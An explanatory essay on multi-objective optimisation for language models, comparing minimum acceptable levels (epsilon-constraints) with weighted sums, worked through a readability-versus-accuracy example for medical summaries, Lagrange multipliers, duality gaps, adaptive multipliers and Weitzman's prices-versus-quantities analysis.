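# Minimum Acceptable Levels Versus Weights for Stating Must-Have Preferences to a Model

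## Two ways to state a must-have

A person who uses a language model usually wants its answers to be accurate, easy to read, short, polite and safe. When these qualities conflict, the person needs to tell the model, or whoever trains it, how they would settle the conflict. There are two standard ways to do this. The person can set a minimum acceptable level for one quality, called a *floor*. For example, they can require accuracy of at least 5 on some scale and ask for the most readable answer that meets it. Or the person can set a *weight*, a number that multiplies the accuracy score before the model adds it to the readability score and aims for the highest total. Researchers in multi-objective optimisation (the search for a best option when several things count) have used both for decades. In some settings a floor and a well-chosen weight lead to the same behaviour, but some floors have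 no matching weight.

A user with no medical training wants plain-language summaries of medical research. Readability matters a good deal to her, but she may act on what she reads and will not accept a summary that gets the findings wrong. Models do run into conflicts between readability and accuracy. *Making Knowledge Accessible* (Githinji, Melliou and colleagues, 2025) compared biomedical abstracts simplified by two mid-sized models, Mistral Small 3 and Qwen 2.5, with simplifications by human experts. Qwen's text was the easiest to read on the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which estimates the US school grade a text requires. It scored about 11.5, compared with 11.8 for Mistral's and 12.7 for the experts'. Qwen's text also strayed furthest from the source, scoring 0.89 on BERTScore, an automatic measure of how closely two texts agree in meaning, while Mistral's and the experts' both scored 0.91.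 The gaps are small, and a different readability formula ranked the experts' text as by far the easiest, so the study is better evidence that the conflict exists than of its size.

*ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a related trade-off in a study of 50 lay readers. Participants understood health summaries better when a model had tailored the text to their own questions than when they read a standard expert-written version, though practice may have helped because the expert versions always came first. But tailoring also raised the risk of invented claims.

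The user could ask the model for the most readable answer that scores at least 5 on accuracy. Or she could tell it that one point of accuracy is worth three points of readability. People already set levels in requests like this, though more often for readability than for accuracy. *RephQA* (2025), a study of answers to public-health questions, has models write at a requested reading level, such as fifth grade, and checks whether the answers are still accurate.

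### Policies, scores and the front

A *policy* is the rule by which a model answers a prompt, usually a probability distribution over possible responses. Training changes the policy, and to train it towards a quality the developer needs a number for that quality. The number comes from a *reward model*, a second model that learns to score responses. In the usual recipe, which *One Model for All* (2026) sets out, the developer starts from pairs of responses to the same prompt where a person preferred one to the other, and fits the reward model by maximising the average over all pairs of

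log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the response the person preferred, y⁻ is the one they rejected, and r is the score. The function σ turns the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1, which gets closer to 1 as the preferred response's lead grows. Fitting therefore raises the scores of preferred responses relative to the others. The developer then adjusts the policy so that its responses score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

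A reward model gives only one score, so the user with the medical summaries needs two scores from separate reward models, r for readability and a for accuracy. Suppose the model must choose one of only three ways to summarise a paper, and each way always earns the same scores.

| Behaviour | What the summary is like | Readability (r) | Accuracy (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reads like a magazine, drops most figures and caveats | 10 | 2 |
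| B | Plain words, main finding and its limits intact | 6 | 5 |
| C | Close to the original abstract | 4 | 10 |

An option is *Pareto optimal* if no other available option is at least as good on every quality and better on at least one. The Pareto optimal outcomes make up the *Pareto front*, or *front*. The name honours the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who wrote about the welfare of a society's members in 1906. *Vilfredo Pareto and Multi-objective Optimization* (Ehrgott, 2012) reports that mathematicians worked with the idea for about twenty years before they began using his name for it.

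All three behaviours lie on the front, because any move between them that improves one score worsens the other. Going from A to B gains 3 points of accuracy and loses 4 of readability, going from B to C gains 5 and loses 2, and going from A to C gains 8 and loses 6. A fourth behaviour with scores (5, 4) would be off the front, because B scores higher on both qualities, and a user who cares about both has no reason to want the fourth. To choose between A, B and C, the model needs to know something about the user.

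### The wish as a weight

If the user states a weight, the model's problem is to

maximise r + λa

where λ (lambda) is the weight on accuracy relative to readability. This is a *weighted sum*: a single objective, made by multiplying scores by weights and adding them. Papers on language models often write it with one weight for each quality and make the weights add up to 1. *Meta-Aligner* (2026) does so, and reads each weight as the relative importance of its objective. For two qualities this comes to the same thing. Weights of 0.25 on readability and 0.75 on accuracy give 0.25r + 0.75a, and dividing by 0.25 leaves r + 3a, which ranks every behaviour in the same order.

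The weight is a rate of exchange, so with λ = 3 the user would give up as many as three points of readability for one point of accuracy. Economists call this a marginal rate of substitution. Miettinen (1994) points out in *On the Methodology of Multiobjective Optimization with Applications* that weights are such rates when the decision maker supplies them in advance.

With λ = 3, behaviour A totals 10 + 6 = 16, B totals 6 + 15 = 21 and C totals 4 + 30 = 34, so the model chooses C. With λ = 0.5, the totals are 11, 8.5 and 9, so the model chooses A. Both choices must lie on the front, because if another behaviour were at least as good on both scores and better on one, its total would be higher for any positive λ and the model would have chosen it instead. A behaviour on the front may still not be the best choice for any weight, and these two values of λ are not enough to tell whether any λ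 leads to B.

### The wish as a floor

If the user states a floor, the problem is to

maximise r subject to a ≥ b

where b is the lowest accuracy that she accepts. This is an *epsilon-constraint problem*: maximise one quality and hold each of the others to a level. Mathematicians write ε (epsilon) for the level, hence the name. With more qualities there are more floors, one for each quality except the one to be maximised, and *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) gives the problem in that general form.

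Set b at 5. Behaviour A, with an accuracy of 2, is out. B and C both meet the floor, and B is the more readable of the two, 6 against 4, so the answer is B. A behaviour that meets every floor is *feasible*, and so is a floor that at least one available behaviour meets. Moving the floor moves the answer in jumps:

| Floor on accuracy (b) | Feasible behaviours | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or lower | A, B, C | A |
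| above 2, up to 5 | B, C | B |
| above 5, up to 10 | C | C |
| above 10 | none | no solution |

The bottom row shows that a user can set a floor the model cannot meet, here an accuracy of 11, whereas every λ in this example leads to some behaviour. A smaller risk is that if two behaviours met the floor and were equally readable, the model might return the less accurate one, because the problem as written does not distinguish between them. Miettinen proves that the answer is sure to lie on the front when it is the only solution.

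Many authors state the problem in terms of something to keep low instead of a quality to keep high. For example, in *Adaptive Methods for Multiobjective Unit Commitment*, Tevruez and Kannan (2025) schedule power stations by minimising either production cost or carbon emissions while putting an upper bound on the other. An upper bound on a quantity is equivalent to a lower bound on its negative, so "at most 3 errors" is the same condition as "minus the number of errors is at least −3".

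### Where the two statements come from

Miettinen cites Gass and Saaty (1955) and Zadeh (1963) for the weighted sum. Haimes, Lasdon and Wismer introduced the epsilon-constraint method in *On a Bicriterion Formulation of the Problems of Integrated System Identification* (1971). Miettinen classes both as methods that generate the front before anyone states a preference. An analyst solves the problem repeatedly with different weights or levels, and the decision maker picks one of the solutions. The user with the medical summaries, however, has to choose her weight or level first, often without knowing which behaviours are available.

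Work on language models has adopted both forms. The weighted sum is more common, and *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) calls it the typical way to combine several reward models. The user can also supply the weights after training. Floors are less common but no longer rare. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) trains a model on a primary objective while holding the secondary ones above an adjustable threshold, and Safe RLHF, a well-known training method, puts a ceiling on a learned harm score. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies the thresholds while the model generates its response, for instance by making a reply as helpful as possible provided that it is funny enough. Its psychological rationale is that people often maximise what they care about most and ask only that the rest be good enough.

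A user can combine the two forms. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses minimum levels for one group of objectives and weights for the other. For example, a user could set a minimum level for accuracy and weight readability against brevity as she likes.

### Must-haves and strong preferences

People use the word "must" loosely, for both must-haves and strong preferences. Strictly, a *must-have* is a minimum level of some quality, and any outcome below it is unacceptable however good it is in other ways. Someone with a *strong preference* will accept less of the quality in exchange for a large enough gain in something else.

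The two ways of stating a must-have can lead to different choices. Suppose a new behaviour D has scores (10, 4), so it is as readable as A but one point below the accuracy floor, and the only alternative is B. A user with λ = 3 scores D at 22 and B at 21, and chooses D. A user with a must-have at 5 rejects D. Raising the weight makes a shortfall in accuracy harder to offset, but doesn't rule it out. At λ = 10, D loses to B by 50 to 56, but a behaviour with scores (10, 4.7) would win with 57. In general, a shortfall of δ in accuracy lowers the total by λδ points, and any larger gain in readability outweighs it. Readability stops at 10 in this example and B has 6, so the largest possible gain over B is 4 points, which outweighs any shortfall smaller than 4/λ. That limit is 0.04 of a point at λ = 100, and it stays above zero for every finite λ.

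A strong preference is laxer than a must-have below the minimum level but more demanding above it, which is easier to overlook. The user with the must-have is satisfied at 5 and prefers B to C because B is more readable. The user with λ = 3 prefers C by a wide margin because she gives each extra point of accuracy the same weight, even well above 5.

Someone who held that accuracy always comes first would rank behaviours by accuracy and use readability only to break ties. They would choose C here, and would still choose it if its readability fell to zero. Neither user holds this view. "Accuracy is non-negotiable" can express it, but more often means that the speaker won't accept accuracy below a certain level.

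Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same distinction for developers, with constraints for non-negotiable requirements and weights for soft preferences. They worry that a requirement turns into a preference when a developer writes it as a weight. Suppose a developer requires that a language model produce no unsafe responses, but trains it with a fixed weight on safety. The model may then produce a few unsafe responses in exchange for a little extra helpfulness, though nobody stated that exchange as a goal. This is an illustration in a position paper, not an experiment, but the arithmetic of D and B works the same way.

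They also concede that the opposite mistake is possible. When a problem has no clear threshold, a hard constraint may draw too sharp a line between acceptable and unacceptable. This may well be true for the user with the summaries, since it would be a little odd for her to be happy with 5.0 and appalled by 4.9. If she would accept 4.9 for a big enough gain in readability, she has a strong preference, and a floor of 5 misstates it. If a 4.9 to her means a summary that gets a dose wrong, and no gain in readability would make up for that, she has a must-have. Even then, she could give the model a weight and get a summary she accepts, depending on which behaviours are available.

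## What a floor fixes and what a weight fixes

Whether a weight can get the user the same summary as her floor depends on the shape of the front. The simplest case is a *convex* problem. With two qualities, this means that for every point on the straight line between two outcomes the model can reach, it can also reach an outcome at least as good. The front then has no dents, and each further point of accuracy requires giving up at least as much readability as the one before. Almost every floor on such a front has a matching weight, but if the front has dents, some floors have none.

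Three isolated behaviours are too few to show this. Suppose instead that the user has a model that can move gradually from magazine prose to something close to the original abstract, and that its front is the quarter circle

r² + a² = 100

with both scores between 0 and 10. If she sets an accuracy floor of 6, the most readable summary that meets it has r = √(100 − 36) = 8. If she sets the floor at 8, she gets r = 6.

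### Turning a floor into a weight

The standard tool for the conversion is the *Lagrangian*, which for this problem is

L = r + λ(a − b)

Here b is the floor, and λ ≥ 0 is its *Lagrange multiplier*. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* describes the Lagrangian as a weighted sum of the objective and the constraint functions. The term −λb is the same for every behaviour, so the behaviour with the highest L also has the highest r + λa. The multiplier is therefore a weight on accuracy, and the task is to find the value that makes accuracy exactly b.

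On the quarter circle, a small gain in accuracy lowers readability by a/r points for each point gained. The total r + λa rises while a/r is below λ and falls once a/r is above it, so the model stops where a/r = λ. An accuracy floor of 6 therefore corresponds to λ = 6/8 = 0.75, and a floor of 8 corresponds to λ = 8/6, or about 1.33.

| Floor on accuracy (b) | Best readability | Matching weight (λ) |
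|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.8 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 6 | 1.33 |
| 9.5 | 3.1 | 3.04 |
| 10 | 0 | none |

Conversely, a weight of λ gives an accuracy of 10λ/√(1 + λ²). A user who says that one point of accuracy is worth three of readability (λ = 3) gets an accuracy of about 9.5 and a readability of about 3.2, which may be more extreme than she intended.

The bottom row of the table is an exception. Only one behaviour has an accuracy of 10, and its readability is zero. Under any finite weight, the model does better by giving up a little accuracy for some readability. *Constrained optimization using multiple objective programming* (Klamroth and Tind, 2006) states the classical theorem with a condition that excludes such cases. In a convex problem, the best solution under the floors is also the best solution for some weighted sum, provided that at least one solution exceeds every floor (floors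 on linear functions need only be met).

Ramirez and colleagues' proof of a similar result shows why convexity matters. At the best behaviour that meets the floor, the right multiplier makes the gains and losses from any small change cancel out. In a convex problem the Lagrangian has only one peak, so a behaviour that no small change can improve is the best overall.

A straight stretch of front causes a milder problem. If the front were the line r + a = 10, a weight just below 1 would send the model to an accuracy of 0, and a weight just above 1 would send it to an accuracy of 10. At a weight of exactly 1, every behaviour on the line has the same total. The floor of 6 therefore has a matching weight, but that weight doesn't single out the behaviour that the floor would. This can't happen on the quarter circle, because it curves everywhere.

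### The multiplier as a price

The multiplier is also the rate at which readability falls per extra unit of accuracy required. At a floor of 6, the rate is 0.75. If the user raises the floor to 6.1, the best readability falls from 8 to about 7.92, close to the value this rate gives. If she raises it to 7, readability falls to 7.14, a loss of 0.86 instead of 0.75, because the rate increases as the floor rises.

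Economists call such a multiplier a *shadow price*. The lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* derive it from how the best attainable value changes with the level b. The behaviour and the multiplier λ both shift with b, but to a first approximation neither shift affects L. The shift in behaviour has no effect because the behaviour already maximises L, and the shift in λ has none because a − b is zero. The best attainable value therefore changes at the rate −λ, which is the direct effect of b on L.

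A floor that makes no difference to the answer has a matching weight, or multiplier, of zero. Among the three behaviours A, B and C, a floor of 1 on accuracy is *slack* because the most readable summary, A, already has an accuracy of 2, so the user would get the same summary without the floor. In general, either the answer sits exactly on the floor or the multiplier is zero, which mathematicians write as λ(a − b) = 0. The same rule holds when a user puts weights on some qualities and floors on others. *A Homotopy Continuation Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (Ogunleye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) includes it among the conditions that a Pareto optimal solution satisfies, under mild assumptions, with a weight for each objective and a multiplier for each constraint.

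Even when the multiplier λ is wrong, the highest L it gives is an upper bound on the readability that the floor allows, as Klamroth and Tind note. This is because any behaviour that meets the floor has a − b of zero or more, so its L is at least as high as its readability. With a floor of 6 on the quarter circle, the bound is 10 at λ = 0, about 8.18 at λ = 0.5, exactly 8 at λ = 0.75 and about 8.14 at λ = 1. The bound is lowest at the matching weight, where it equals the readability that the user gets.

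### Same statement, different model

A user who knows the front has little reason to care whether she gives a floor or a weight. The choice matters when the front changes and her number doesn't. This can easily happen, because a provider may replace the model, or the next paper may be harder to put into plain words than the last.

Suppose accuracy is easier for a new model, so that its front is r²/100 + a²/400 = 1 and accuracy can reach 20. Or suppose accuracy is harder, so that the front is r²/100 + a²/25 = 1 and accuracy can reach only 5. The user keeps either her weight of 0.75 or her floor of 6, both of which led to the same summary on the original model.

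| Model | Result with weight 0.75 | Result with floor 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | r = 8, a = 6 | r = 8, a = 6 |
| Accuracy easier | r = 5.5, a = 16.6 | r = 9.5, a = 6 |
| Accuracy harder | r = 9.4, a = 1.8 | no solution |

A weight fixes the rate at which accuracy is traded against other goals, so the accuracy level can change from model to model. With a floor, the level stays fixed and the rate changes, here from 0.75 on the original model to about 0.16 on the model for which accuracy is easier to achieve.

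With the easier model, the better result depends on what the user meant. If 0.75 was really her rate of exchange, the weight gives her a total of about 18.0 and the floor gives her 14.0. If she needed an accuracy of 6 and had no use for more, the weight has made her summaries harder to read than they were on the old model, for no benefit to her.

With the harder model, the weight leads to a summary that reads very well but has an accuracy of 1.8. Nothing in the procedure alerts her to this. She could measure the accuracy, but she never stated a level to compare it with. With the floor, she learns that the model can't do what she asked. For someone who may act on a medical summary, that seems clearly better than receiving an inaccurate one without warning.

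Ramirez and colleagues make the same point about accountability. Suppose a developer must keep a classifier's fairness gap at zero but trains the classifier with a fixed penalty on the gap. The developer can lower the penalty, call it routine tuning, and report only the classifier's accuracy. Relaxing a stated limit, by contrast, visibly changes the problem, so other people can contest it.

They also argue that levels carry over between models and tasks more naturally than coefficients, because a level has the units of the quantity it limits. A coefficient depends on the scales of both scores. If the developer replaces the readability scorer with one that gives scores twice as large, the user must double her weight on accuracy to get the same summary, while her floor needs no change. But a floor still depends on the scale of its own score. If a new accuracy scorer gives a 6 to summaries that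 used to get a 4, the same floor sets a laxer standard without any warning to the user.

### Defects of the floor and their repairs

The harder model shows the best-known defect of a floor, which is that it can be infeasible. A sensible precaution is to maximise accuracy alone first and see how high it goes. This is not enough with several floors, because the model may be able to meet each one separately but not all at once. On the quarter circle, a readability of 8 and an accuracy of 8 are each possible, but not together, because 8² + 8² is 128, which is over the limit of 100. Tevruez and Kannan note that choosing levels gets more complicated as the number of objectives grows.

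A user who would rather have a near miss than no answer can make the floor *elastic*. Ehrgott and Ruzika (2008), in *Improved ε-Constraint Method for Multiobjective Programming*, propose this because they consider the inflexibility of the constraints a weakness of the method. In the simplest version, a variable u stands for the shortfall and the problem becomes

maximise r − μu subject to a + u ≥ b and u ≥ 0

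where μ is the charge for each point of shortfall. Take a floor of 6 and μ = 10. On the original model the answer is still r = 8 and a = 6, because a shortfall would cost 10 per point and save only about 0.75. On the harder model, the answer is now an accuracy of 4.9 and a readability of 2.0, with a shortfall of 1.1 that the user can see.

She may not like that summary much. A lower μ would make it more readable but less accurate, so she still has to choose a weight. That weight matters only when meeting the floor would reduce readability by more than μ per point of accuracy. An elastic floor is also not strictly a must-have, since it becomes a strong preference when meeting it would sacrifice enough elsewhere.

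A floor also gives no credit for accuracy above the required level. This suits a user who needs 6 and no more, but Klamroth and Tind observe that many real constraints are softer than they look. The levels often rest on estimates, and decision makers may accept a slight violation for a large gain elsewhere, or value an improvement beyond the limit. The remedy for the missing credit is to put a small weight on accuracy above the floor:

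maximise r + ρ(a − b) subject to a ≥ b

With the three behaviours and a floor of 5, B scores 6 and C scores 4 + 5ρ, so the answer is B when ρ is below 0.4 and C when it is above. A user who sets ρ above 0.4 is telling the model that they want extra accuracy, which they could not express with the floor alone.

The same term fixes a third defect, which arises from ties. Suppose the model also had a behaviour E with a readability of 6 and an accuracy of 7. E ties with B on readability, so the model could return B, which is less accurate. Klamroth and Tind state that every solution of the floor problem is *weakly efficient*, meaning that no alternative beats it on every quality, and that at least one of the tied solutions is Pareto optimal. With ρ = 0.01, E scores 6.02 and B scores 6, so they no longer tie.

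Software for finding whole fronts often includes this repair. In the augmented epsilon-constraint method of Mavrotas (2009), which Nikas and colleagues describe, a *slack variable* measures the distance between the score and the required level, and the objective includes a small reward for that slack.

The user can avoid choosing ρ by adding a second optimisation stage. The model first finds the highest readability that the floor allows, here 6. It then finds the most accurate behaviour with a readability of at least 6, which is E. GAMS's *eps-Constraint Method for Multiobjective Optimization*, an implementation for a commercial modelling system, uses such stages to find the range of each objective, then uses a modified objective. The second stage also serves as a test, because Tevruez and Kannan explain that a solution is Pareto optimal only if it also solves the problem with the roles of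 the qualities reversed. B fails this test and E passes it.

### Letting training find the weight

Someone who trains a model under a floor rarely knows the front, and so can't calculate the matching weight in advance. An *adaptive multiplier* finds it during training. The procedure is a loop:

1. Start with λ = 0, so that the model aims only for readability.
2. Measure the current accuracy a and compare it with the floor b.
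3. Replace λ with λ + η(b − a), or with 0 if the result is negative.
4. Train the model a little further towards a high r + λa, then go back to step 2.

The *dual step size* η controls how fast the multiplier changes. The weight on accuracy rises when accuracy is below the floor, because b − a is then positive, and falls when accuracy is above it, which lets the model recover some readability. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a fixed penalty is the special case η = 0, where the weight stays at its starting value.

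In this example, the quarter circle has a floor of 6 and η = 0.1. For simplicity, the model finds the best behaviour for the current weight in every round, instead of taking a small training step. In the first round λ = 0 and a = 0, so the shortfall is 6 and the new weight is 0.6. That weight gives an accuracy of about 5.1 and a shortfall of about 0.9, which raises the weight to about 0.69. The next two weights are about 0.72 and 0.74, and they settle at 0.75, where accuracy equals the floor.

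On the harder model, where accuracy can't exceed 5, the shortfall is always at least 1, so the weight goes up by at least 0.1 every round indefinitely. Ramirez and colleagues mention that this is a useful diagnostic, because a multiplier that keeps growing often means that the model can't meet the constraint.

On the easier model, the same step size fails for another reason. The weight goes from 0 to 0.6, where accuracy overshoots to about 15.4. The correction is so large that the weight returns to 0, and the cycle repeats forever. With η = 0.02, the weight settles at the correct value of about 0.16. The step size therefore still needs tuning, and the weight can oscillate. Ramirez and colleagues recommend damping any oscillation with proportional–integral control, an engineering technique that responds to the current violation as well as the accumulated ones, but this adds its own settings.

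### How much tuning each method takes

In the 2026 version of their position paper, Ramirez and colleagues report two small experiments on whether a dual step size is any easier to choose than a weight.

The first concerns a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. At least 50% of its connections had to be switched off, a property called *sparsity*, which reduces the computation needed to run it. The researchers penalised active connections with a fixed coefficient. A coefficient of 0.001 left 84.5% of the connections active, and a coefficient of 1 left 25.3%. They then searched between these values by bisection, halving the range each time on a logarithmic scale, and got 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and finally 50.5%, which was within their tolerance of one percentage point. The search took seven complete training runs. A constrained method can reach the target in one, according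 to an earlier study by some of the same researchers.

In the researchers' timings, adding the constraint lengthened a sparsity run of about eight minutes by 1.6% and a much shorter classification run by 5.2%. Avoiding six runs saves more time than that. The experiment gives weaker evidence that a badly chosen coefficient harms the result. The researchers say that overshooting the sparsity target reduces performance, but training accuracy was between 99.96% and 100% in all seven runs, including the one that removed three quarters of the connections.

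In the second experiment, a simple classifier had to sort 400 points into two classes while giving class 0 an average predicted probability of at least 70%. The researchers tried the same 20 values, zero and 19 numbers from 0.0001 to 100, both as fixed coefficients and as dual step sizes. None of the coefficients came within one percentage point of the target. A coefficient of 1 gave an average probability of 54%, and the next value, 2.15, gave 75% and lowered accuracy to 74%. Fifteen of the step sizes hit the target with 84% accuracy. The five smallest missed it because the multiplier grew too slowly or, at zero, didn't grow at all.

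The score of 15 to 0 slightly overstates the adaptive method's advantage. Neighbouring coefficients on the list differ by a factor of more than two, and the researchers concede that a finer sweep may well find one that works between 1 and 2.15. An obvious candidate is 1.83, where the multiplier settled in nearly all the successful runs. The comparison does show that a wide range of step sizes works, while a good coefficient lies in a narrow band that the developer has to find. Both tasks are tiny compared with training a language model, where noise in the measured scores makes the multiplier fluctuate.

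Ramirez and colleagues concede that some problems have no clear threshold, and that a fixed penalty is simpler to implement and often good enough after moderate tuning. But they argue that constrained methods can keep most of the same training pipeline, and that an acceptable trade-off is not the same as meeting a requirement. This argument is convincing only if the requirement is non-negotiable. A user who would be content with any accuracy between 5 and 7 may do just as well with two or three training runs at different weights.

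Constraints face two further objections. Constrained training can be hard, since the developer estimates the constraint from small batches of data and the process may oscillate or diverge. And a model that meets a floor on its training data may miss it on new data. Ramirez and colleagues answer that penalties don't remove either difficulty. That seems right, but a model trained to meet a floor of 6 may still score lower in use, so a constraint gives the user less assurance than the word suggests.

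### Prices, quantities and an uncertain front

Economists have studied a similar choice. A government that wants cleaner air can order factories to meet a standard, or it can charge them for pollution and let them decide how much to clean up. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman asked which works better when the government is unsure what cleaning up will cost. He wrote about regulation, so his result applies to floors and weights only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, with a floor corresponding to the ordered quantity and a weight to the price.

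Weitzman starts from the point that with full knowledge the two instruments are equivalent, given the usual convexity. He adds that the right price is no easier to name than the right quantity, because both require the same information. The difference comes from errors. Let accuracy be the output, let the readability lost be its cost, and let the benefit be what accuracy is worth to the user. Three quantities matter:

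- s, the rate at which the value of an extra point of accuracy falls as accuracy rises;
- c, the rate at which the cost of an extra point rises;
- σ², the variance of the shock to that cost, which the user can't foresee.

Before seeing the shock, she sets the best floor or the best weight she can. Suppose an extra point of accuracy then turns out to cost α more than she expected. Under the floor, accuracy stays where it is. Under the weight, the model lowers accuracy by α/c, at which point the cost of the last point equals the weight again. Compared with what she would have paid at the expected price, this cut saves an additional α²/(2c) in cost, but it also loses an additional sα²/(2c²) in benefit. Subtracting the loss and averaging over all possible shocks gives the expected advantage of the weight over the floor:

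σ²(c − s) / (2c²)

If σ² and c are both 1, the weight's advantage over the floor is −1.5 at s = 4, so the floor is better, and +0.375 at s = 0.25, so the weight is better. A high s describes a user for whom accuracy matters a great deal up to some level and little beyond it. Weitzman's examples include the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming, and an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price per flight might attract too few aircraft, which would be a disaster, or too many, which would be pointless. A summary that must get the dose right is a similar case. A low s describes a user who values each point of accuracy about equally, and she does better to state that value and let the model respond to it.

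When c is close to zero, a small error in the weight changes accuracy a lot, and the loss from using a weight can grow without limit. With σ² = s = 1 and c = 0.1, for example, the weight's advantage is −45. The weight can have a very large advantage only when c and s are both close to zero and s is smaller than c. Weitzman concludes that planners who don't know the curves well will often prefer quantities because they protect better against very bad mistakes.

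The formula leaves out uncertainty about the benefit because it harms the floor and the weight equally when it is uncorrelated with uncertainty about the cost. A positive correlation favors the floor. For example, the papers that are hardest to simplify accurately may also be the ones where errors do the most damage, and a weight would then reduce accuracy when the user needs it most. In the example with s = 0.25, a covariance of 0.5 between the cost and benefit shocks turns the weight's advantage of 0.375 into a disadvantage of 0.125.

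The analogy has limits. Weitzman's formula is an approximation for small shocks, and the producer in his model can always deliver the ordered quantity at some cost, but the harder model in the medical example can't reach an accuracy of 6 at all. His formula also leaves out practical matters that he discusses separately, such as measurement. A price starts at a disadvantage when it is easy to check whether an output passes a test but hard to measure the output on a continuous scale. For example, a reader may be able to check that a summary states the correct dose without being able to score its accuracy out of 10.

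The user can combine a floor with a weight. Weitzman (2018) notes in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* that a price combined with limits on quantity should do better in expectation than either alone, since a pure price and a pure quantity are special cases of the combination. He credits the insight to Roberts and Spence (1976). For the user with the summaries, the combination is a floor of 6 on accuracy and a weight of 0.75 on accuracy above it. On the original model, it gives her the usual r = 8 and a = 6. On the easier model, it gives the same answer as the weight alone, with an accuracy of 16.6. On the harder model, it has no solution, so she learns that the model can't meet her minimum before she relies on its summaries. She does have to supply two numbers, and both must reflect what she actually wants.

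## Floors that no weight can reach

An accuracy floor of 5 gives the user behaviour B, the plain-language summary that keeps the main finding and its limits. To get B from a weight instead, she needs a λ that makes B's total, 6 + 5λ, at least as high as the totals of A and C.

- B matches or beats A if 6 + 5λ ≥ 10 + 2λ, which means λ ≥ 4/3.
- B matches or beats C if 6 + 5λ ≥ 4 + 10λ, which means λ ≤ 0.4.

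No number is both at least 4/3 and at most 0.4, so no weight leads to B.

| Weight (λ) | Total of A | Total of B | Total of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.4 | 7 | 6 | A |
| 0.4 | 10.8 | 8 | 8 | A |
| 0.75 | 11.5 | 9.75 | 11.5 | A or C |
| 4/3 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 17.3 | C |
| 3 | 16 | 21 | 34 | C |

When λ is between 0.4 and 4/3, where someone who wanted a compromise would probably look, B has the lowest total of the three. A user who tuned the weight by trial and error would see accuracy jump from 2 to 10 as λ passed 0.75, and might well conclude that the model had nothing in between. She could still meet her floor by setting a high weight, which would select C, but she would lose two points of readability unnecessarily.

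### The duality gap

For any λ, the highest value of the Lagrangian L = r + λ(a − b) is an upper bound on the readability that the floor allows. With b = 5, L is 10 − 3λ for A, 6 for B and 4 + 5λ for C, so the bound is

max(10 − 3λ, 6, 4 + 5λ)

A's value falls as λ rises, and C's value rises. They cross where 10 − 3λ = 4 + 5λ, at λ = 0.75, and both are then 7.75. A smaller λ makes A's value higher than that, and a larger λ makes C's value higher, so 7.75 is the lowest bound that any multiplier gives. Mathematicians call it the *dual value*. The best readability that any behaviour meeting the floor attains is B's 6, and the difference is the *duality gap*:

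7.75 − 6 = 1.75

On the quarter circle with a floor of 6, the lowest bound and the readability the user got were both 8, so the gap was zero.

The dual value is the readability at the point on the straight line from A to C where accuracy is 5. No single behaviour lies at that point, but a mixture of A and C reaches it on average.

Weights can select the right answer even when the gap is positive. With a floor of 6, only C is feasible, and its readability is 4. The lowest bound is 7, so the gap is 3, yet a weight of 1 selects C. The gap arises here because C is 4 points above the floor and those points raise the Lagrangian. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, give three conditions that together prove a behaviour is the best one under a floor: it has the highest weighted sum for a given multiplier, it meets the floor, and it sits exactly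 on the floor unless the multiplier is zero. C fails the last condition at a floor of 6 and meets it at a floor of 10.

### A straight line and a dented front

Plot accuracy, a, on the horizontal axis and readability, r, on the vertical axis. For a given weight λ, all outcomes with the same total T lie on the line r = T − λa. Raising T moves the line upwards without changing its slope, and the model chooses the behaviour that the line touches last. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (Raimundo, Ferreira and Von Zuben, 2020) describes the method this way, with the weights setting the slope of a line that ends up tangent to the set of outcomes.

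At λ = 0.75 the line touches both A and C and passes 1.75 points above B. A smaller weight makes the line flatter, so it touches only A, and a larger weight makes it steeper, so it touches only C. B is below the line in both cases.

A point on the front is *supported* if it is optimal for some weighted sum, and *unsupported* otherwise. A and C are supported, but B is not. B would need a readability above 7.75 to be the only choice at some weight. If it scored 8, it would be chosen at any weight between about 0.67 and 0.8, which is still a narrow range to find for someone who doesn't know the front.

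Behaviour E, with a readability of 6 and an accuracy of 7, is also unsupported, but only just, because the line from A to C has a readability of 6.25 at that accuracy. If the model could produce E, a floor of 6 would lead to it, while the weights would still lead only to A or C.

With more than two qualities, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, a *hyperplane*. Raimundo and colleagues, citing Koski (1985) and Das and Dennis (1997), state the general rule that no weighted sum can reach an outcome unless some hyperplane touches the set of outcomes there and keeps the whole set on one side. For problems made up of yes-or-no decisions, *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution*, a letter in *Operations Research*, similarly states that multipliers can produce an optimal solution only if it is an extreme point, meaning a corner of the convex set that the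 problem's linear conditions define.

Trying more weights doesn't help, as Kumar and Vladimirsky (2009) argue in *An Efficient Method for Multiobjective Optimal Control*. They consider a vehicle that has to reach a target as fast as possible on limited fuel. An earlier method minimised a weighted average of travel time and fuel use, and changed the weights until a route met the fuel limit. They object that this finds only the convex part of the front, and so may select a suboptimal route. Their own method adds the remaining fuel to the vehicle's state, so the calculation tracks the limit directly. This works on a front of any shape, but each limit adds a dimension to the equation that has to be solved.

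### What weights and floors can reach in general

Klamroth and Tind state a result from Geoffrion (1968) that gives two conditions under which weights can reach a point on the front. If the set of outcomes is convex and the point is *properly efficient*, the point is optimal for some weighted sum with all weights above zero. A point is properly efficient if there is a limit to how much of one quality the user could gain for each unit of another they give up.

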